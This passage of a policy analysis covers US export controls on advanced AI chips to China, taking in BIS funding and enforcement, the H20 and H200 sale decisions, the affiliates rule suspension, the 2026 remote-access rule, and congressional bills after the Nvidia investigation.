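Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) reported that the House committee's bill for 2026 matched the administration's request. Grunewald and Fist give that request as $313 million. The Senate committee offered $211 million, according to the same outlet's report on the Senate bill. The final figure, enacted in January 2026, was $235 million, much closer to the Senate's. It included several million dollars specifically for semiconductor enforcement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing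 Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

The 2027 request would nearly double the budget again. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that enforcement spending would rise from $122 million to $301 million and enforcement positions from 299 to 669. The number of enforcement officials stationed abroad would rise from 25 to 65. Of the 370 new positions, 290 are for agents and 23 for support specialists, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The other 57 would develop leads and help prosecute cases, going by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

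In May 2026 the House committee voted 32 to 28 to approve a spending bill with the full $450 million for BIS. The Senate committee's bill has $414.2 million, but its text was still marked as a committee draft on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year it was meant to fund.

### Is money the constraint?

BIS official Kessler testified that the agency's enforcement staff have more cases and leads than they can handle. Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, said as the agency's enforcement chief that its resources were "spread thin."

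The record on penalties complicates this, because they rose roughly twentyfold in a year when BIS's budget did not grow. BIS reported $16 million in civil and criminal penalties for 2024 and $324 million for 2025. Administrative penalties, which BIS imposes itself, went from $10 million to $108 million, and criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution went from $6 million to $216 million. But $95 million of the administrative total came from a single settlement with Cadence, a maker of chip design software. Without it, administrative penalties would have been about $13 million, or about $3 million more than in 2024. Indictments are a steadier measure because one large company cannot distort them as much. They rose from 112 to 162, a far smaller proportional increase than in penalties.

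Penalties do not measure how many chips reach China, either. The largest settlements involved American companies that sold software and chipmaking equipment, and such companies are much easier to fine than shell companies in Southeast Asia. A rise in penalties could also reflect more violations.

Grunewald and Fist say that enforcement pays for itself, a claim Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick repeated to Congress, but the same caution applies. By Peters's figures, BIS spent $87 million on enforcement in fiscal 2025 and generated about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. That average return depends on a few big cases, so it does not show how much the next 290 agents would bring in. Revenue might even fall if the agents deterred violations, but they would still be worth paying for.

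Some of the most important decisions cost almost nothing. BIS says the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for sales to companies on the Entity List, most of them for SMIC and Huawei, compared with only 16 granted in the last nine months of 2025. That change required a new policy but no additional licensing officers. Grunewald and Fist report that BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew it was breaking the rules, but has been reluctant to do so. The Lawfare commentary calls the agency understaffed and underfunded, but concludes that policy trade-offs inside the government, more than a lack of technical capacity, keep intelligence staff and BIS apart.

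Lawyers who deal with the agency also point to management and politics. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, write that longtime senior officials left or were encouraged to leave, that rulemaking slowed, and that the administration began using controls, such as the affiliates rule, as a bargaining chip. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) adds that licensing slowed. BIS disputes this, reporting that completed applications took an average of 62 days in 2025 and 60 in 2024, but that average leaves out applications still pending. A larger budget can pay for new staff, but they will need years to learn what the departing officials knew.

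Companies also need to understand the rules. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, finds that BIS is emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry, which makes compliance harder. Peters puts more weight on the law, and considers the maximum civil fine too low to deter violations. That maximum is twice the value of the sale or about $374,000, whichever is higher. For a $120 million order it would be $240 million, so his objection is more convincing for small sales, or where BIS seldom catches the seller. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes certifying chip distributors and requiring them to use approved shipping companies.

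More money would clearly help with some of this, particularly inspections abroad. But it would not get BIS inspectors into China, where Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly limit their investigations.

### Which proposals have been adopted?

Congress has partly adopted the proposal for a larger budget. By Peters and Kessler's figures, enforcement received about $35 million of the $44 million increase for 2026, a rise of 40 percent, when the administration had sought 123 percent. The Trump administration's AI action plan calls for a partnership between BIS and the intelligence agencies, but the Lawfare commentary notes that it lacks details. A bipartisan group of senators introduced a whistleblower bill in April 2025. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) describes another Senate bill, which would set up technical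 advisory committees to help with licensing.

Evaluation has made the least progress. The law already requires BIS to report each year on how its controls affect American scientific and technological leadership. In its report for fiscal 2025, the agency wrote that the controls "had a positive impact" and cited its AI agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but it did not estimate lost sales or how far they had set China back. Kessler's summary of the 2027 request lists agents, engineers and $20 million for tariff investigations, but does not mention an evaluation office.

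## How did they respond when Washington loosened controls in 2025 and 2026?

Starting in May 2025, the second Trump administration loosened several controls. It withdrew a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, let Nvidia sell China two chips that officials had blocked, and suspended a rule on Chinese subsidiaries in return for access to rare earths. CNAS writers criticised the chip sales because they expected China to use the chips to catch up and then replace Nvidia anyway. Gertz also objected to Washington taking payment for its approval. By November 2026 the administration was tightening controls again, on data centres outside China, and members of Congress wanted more say over chip sales.

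### The end of the AI Diffusion framework

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion framework, which would have required licences to export advanced AI chips almost anywhere. It sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy with few limits, China and other arms-embargoed countries could buy almost nothing, and everyone else faced caps on total computing power. Officials wanted the caps to stop Chinese companies from obtaining through third countries what they could not import directly.

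In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the framework. It argued that the rule would burden companies and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The repeal made it easier to sell AI to two of those countries, India and the United Arab Emirates, which CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* recommended. But it also left BIS with fewer ways to limit what Chinese companies did through third countries, a problem the government returned to 18 months later.

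### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, to stay under the limits BIS had set in October 2023. One of those limits was a threshold of 4,800 for "total processing performance," which is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H20 scores about 2,400, while the H200, a chip Nvidia sold elsewhere, scores about 15,800. But the H20 moves data in and out of memory at 4 terabytes per second, not far below the H200's 4.8. This combination makes the H20 poor for training large AI systems but fairly good for running them, because a chip answering users' questions spends much of its time fetching data.

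In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and the company expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments. The administration reversed that decision in July. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the sales to China it had allowed.

CNAS's *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), a letter first published in the Wall Street Journal that August, blamed the reversal on lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. It called export controls "a strategic speed bump" that was never meant to be a brick wall, which is close to Chilukuri's view that they can only slow China. It also claimed that the H20 controls appeared to have been working, and cited an admission by DeepSeek's founder that chip controls were his company's biggest constraint. That admission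 supports chip controls in general better than it supports the H20 ban, because he made it in 2024, when the H20 was still on sale in China. The ban itself lasted only three months, which is too short to show much about its effects.

### The affiliates rule and the Busan deal

In September 2025 BIS tightened a different part of the system, the Entity List. The list had applied only to the organisations it named, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The affiliates rule extended the restrictions to any company in which listed organisations together owned 50 percent or more. For example, it covered a company if one listed firm held 30 percent and another held 20 percent. It also counted indirect ownership, through subsidiaries of subsidiaries. The rule addressed the "shell game" that Hull had described to the US-China commission.

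Ten days later, China announced export controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets, motors and many weapons. The controls covered foreign-made products containing small amounts of Chinese material, much as the foreign direct product rule covers foreign products made with American tools. Trump and Xi settled the dispute in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, Washington suspended the affiliates rule for a year, six weeks after it took effect, and China suspended the controls it had announced in October. China also agreed to issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers, which in effect removed some restrictions dating from 2023.

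The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. On the day the Bureau extended its suspension, China extended one of its own, on export controls against 16 American organisations, by two months, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported. Chinese exporters still have to apply for a licence to sell dual-use goods to those organisations. Both governments now have to decide in January what to do next, and a company that sells to a Chinese subsidiary cannot know whether the sale will be legal in the spring.

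### The H200

Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 to China, with 25 percent going to the US government. BIS wrote the decision into its rules on 13 January 2026, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of applications, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The rule also covers comparable chips from other companies. Exporters must show that the sales will not delay American orders, send the chips for independent testing in the United States, and ship less than half as many of each product to China as to American customers.

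The H200's performance score is more than three times the 2023 threshold and more than six times the H20's. The administration defended the sale partly by arguing that Nvidia's best customers had moved on to newer chips, which remained off limits to China. This argument relies on the idea of a relative lead, but Chinese companies could not yet make chips as good as the H200 in quantity, so selling it to them could narrow the gap.

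CNAS writers have also shown how such sales may reduce the supply of chips for American companies. In a May 2026 report on chip shortages, CNAS found that renting an H100, a chip Nvidia sold widely in 2023, cost more than it had several years earlier. Rental prices for older chips normally fall as better ones arrive. Google's chief executive said the company was short of supply even as it expanded, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, limited how much customers could use them at busy times. If American developers will pay more for an H100 than they used to, an H200 is hardly surplus, and selling one to China may mean one fewer for an American company. The condition about American orders addresses this problem, but BIS has to rely heavily on what the exporter tells it about its orders.

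### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

Nvidia and its supporters in the administration argued that the sales would help the United States stay ahead. Chinese AI developers have written much of their software for Nvidia's chips, and adapting it to Huawei's takes time and money. They have less reason to switch while they can buy from Nvidia. Huawei then loses the customers whose orders and complaints would help it improve, and Nvidia earns money it can spend on its next design. Sacks and his colleagues expected the sales to keep Chinese customers "addicted" to American chips, according to *Trump's Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports*, a Washington Post opinion article.

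Some independent groups agree with at least part of this. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) repeats the self-reliance objection and adds that Congress has become so focused on holding China back that it has forgotten what made the United States a leader.

The August 2025 letter that CNAS republished disputes the claim that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American suppliers. The letter argues that high switching costs would not hold Chinese customers as they would in an ordinary market, because China's government has spent decades replacing American suppliers with domestic ones. Beijing can order companies to switch and help pay for it. The letter predicts that China will press Nvidia to reveal how it designs its chips, build up domestic competitors, and then push Nvidia out of China and eventually out of other markets.

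China's next steps support the letter on this point. Khawam reports in Lawfare that Beijing approved imports of the chips while limiting them. If China were becoming dependent on Nvidia, Beijing would presumably let companies buy as many chips as they wanted. The limits would fit a plan to replace Nvidia by importing only enough to cover what Chinese factories could not yet make and keeping the rest of the market for those factories.

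But throttling also weakens the case against the sales, because chips that Beijing keeps out do not help Chinese developers. The letter also does not show that China can switch quickly. Beijing can tell companies to buy from Huawei, but Huawei cannot sell more chips than its factories can make, so some dependence could last for years. The administration's argument is therefore stronger for the next few years than for the long term, but the next few years are also when the extra chips would help Chinese AI companies most.

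### Controls as bargaining chips

Gertz objected to the revenue-sharing deal regardless of how useful the H20 was. He told Reuters in August 2025 that if selling the chip to China was a national security risk, the United States should not sell it, and if it was not a risk, there was no reason to charge extra. A 15 percent payment leaves a chip just as useful to the Chinese military and gives the government a reason to approve more sales, since $10 billion in sales would bring in $1.5 billion.

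The deal also raised legal questions. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* points out that the Constitution bars the federal government from taxing exports, and that the export control statute forbids BIS to charge a fee for considering or issuing a licence. The administration later turned to a 25 percent import tariff to collect its share of H200 revenue. It could charge the tariff because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and they pass through the United States for testing on the way to China. A tariff on imports avoids the wording of the ban on export taxes, though the chips enter the country only so that Nvidia can export them again.

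The suspension of the affiliates rule raised the same concern, though it involved no payment. According to the Congressional Research Service, some former officials worried that Washington was negotiating over national security decisions in exchange for trade concessions or revenue, whereas in the past it had rejected Chinese attempts to negotiate over them. Once China learns that it can get a control suspended by cutting off rare earths, it has more reason to make the same threat again. American officials may also hesitate before writing the next rule. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that BIS staff had been told to avoid tough moves against China during trade talks.

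Trading controls away could also damage the allied cooperation that Kilcrease considers essential. Washington asked the Dutch and Japanese governments to give up sales because, it said, the controls protected everyone's security. Those governments will find it harder to defend the sacrifice at home if the United States relaxes its own rules for money or minerals. Gertz and Kilcrease do favour combining trade and security in negotiations, but their economic security agreements would use trade to obtain controls, whereas the Busan deal gave up a control to restore trade. In *A Year After Liberation Day, Can Trump's Trade Wars Be Salvaged?*, which CNAS published in 2026, they wrote that the administration had "fumbled its opportunity."

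The Busan deal has a reasonable defence. American manufacturers, including weapons makers, had few other sources of rare earths, and the United States suspended the affiliates rule without repealing it. Kilcrease had warned in 2023 that denying China technology uses up leverage, which implies that a control has some value in a negotiation. But this defence applies better to suspending the affiliates rule than to allowing H20 sales. China had a serious threat to withdraw in return for the suspension, whereas the 15 percent on H20 sales came from American companies and won no concession from Beijing.

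### China's exports and the remote-access rule

Trade in AI-related computing hardware rose by more than 56 percent in the first half of 2026 and helped push China's technology exports to a record, which raised the question of whether the controls had worked at all. CNAS's *Did the U.S. Just Lose Its AI Advantage to China?* (2026) introduces a July interview with Daniel Remler, a CNAS fellow, about how Beijing had adapted. It also suggests that China may simply have been benefiting from worldwide demand for data centres. The trade figures are consistent with that explanation, because data centres need many parts that the controls do not cover, and a country can sell large numbers of servers and older chips without being able to make the most advanced ones.

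In *America Must Expand AI Export Controls Amid Talks with China*, an article for CNAS, Remler and Michelle Nie argued that the United States should lengthen its AI lead by "expanding, not weakening" its protections. They listed remote access, the cloud problem that Kilcrease had raised in 2023, among three gaps to close first. Renting chips became more useful to China even after it could buy the H200, because data centres abroad could offer newer chips that it still could not buy.

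Congress had been moving in the same direction. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). BIS then issued its own rule on 16 November, which took effect three days later.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule controls remote access by requiring a licence for the chips themselves. The requirement covers advanced chips used in a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another arms-embargoed country. For example, if a data centre in Malaysia rents thousands of chips to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, the chips need a licence because the parent is Chinese, even though they never go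 to China and the customer is legally Singaporean. The government issued this rule a week after it again postponed another that would also take corporate ownership into account, for subsidiaries of listed companies.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, though exporters must report those sales. This brings back a small part of the AI Diffusion framework, and possibly some of the resentment it caused, since an American cloud company in Malaysia can now get chips more easily than a Malaysian one. Another provision makes it harder for chip factories to accept designs from companies that BIS has not approved, to stop Chinese firms from ordering chips through intermediaries.

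*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. BIS normally writes such rules itself. The announcement does not explain the change, which came while lawmakers were questioning how the Commerce Department had handled exports to China.

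### Congress and the Nvidia investigation

Those questions became more pressing in November 2026. In 2024, Commerce investigators had begun examining Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China. The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and said that Kessler, the head of BIS, had given permission. The case later moved to the Justice Department. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), which compiles press reports, notes that no charges are public and that the Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book."

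Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month amid separate national security concerns. Lawmakers called for investigations of the company, new limits on chip exports and closer oversight of the Commerce Department (Mollenkamp, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*, 2026). Kilcrease and Chilukuri also looked to Congress in a CNAS article, *The Nvidia Scandal Is a Wake-Up Call for Congress*. Nvidia later reinstated Huang and expanded its export compliance programmes (Bangura, *Nvidia announces new national security compliance programs*, 2026). Two House committees interviewed him on 1 December, and he was due before the Senate Banking Committee two days later (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, also faced Senate questions about the sales (Scripps News, *Nvidia chip sales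 to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny*, 2026).

Congress already had several bills to choose from. In June, Feith (2026), a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, had told the Senate Banking Committee that they were a historic package and a rare opportunity.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips, as it can with arms sales |
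| Chip Security Act | Require a way to verify where exported chips are |
| MATCH Act | Tighten controls on more of the semiconductor industry, including chipmaking equipment |
| GAIN AI Act | Give American companies the first right to buy chips before sellers export them to arms-embargoed countries |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to chips that foreign adversaries use through the cloud |

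The first three passed their House committees by large bipartisan majorities, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, a letter urging House leaders to act. The GAIN AI Act most directly addresses the problem that CNAS's report on chip shortages describes. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, said that a country at war does not give its enemy its best weapons (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* argues that the bill would hurt American chipmakers without making the country safer. At least while chips are scarce, though, a company that can sell every chip at home loses little from a ban on selling them to China.

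The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a say in chip sales, including any that an administration wanted to trade for a concession from Beijing. BIS allowed the H200 sales by changing its standard of review, which needed no vote. If the bill has not become law by 3 January 2027, it will expire with the current Congress and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses. Richard Fontaine, who leads CNAS, sees a real prospect of stalemate between them and the White House. The suspension of the affiliates rule ends a week after they take over.
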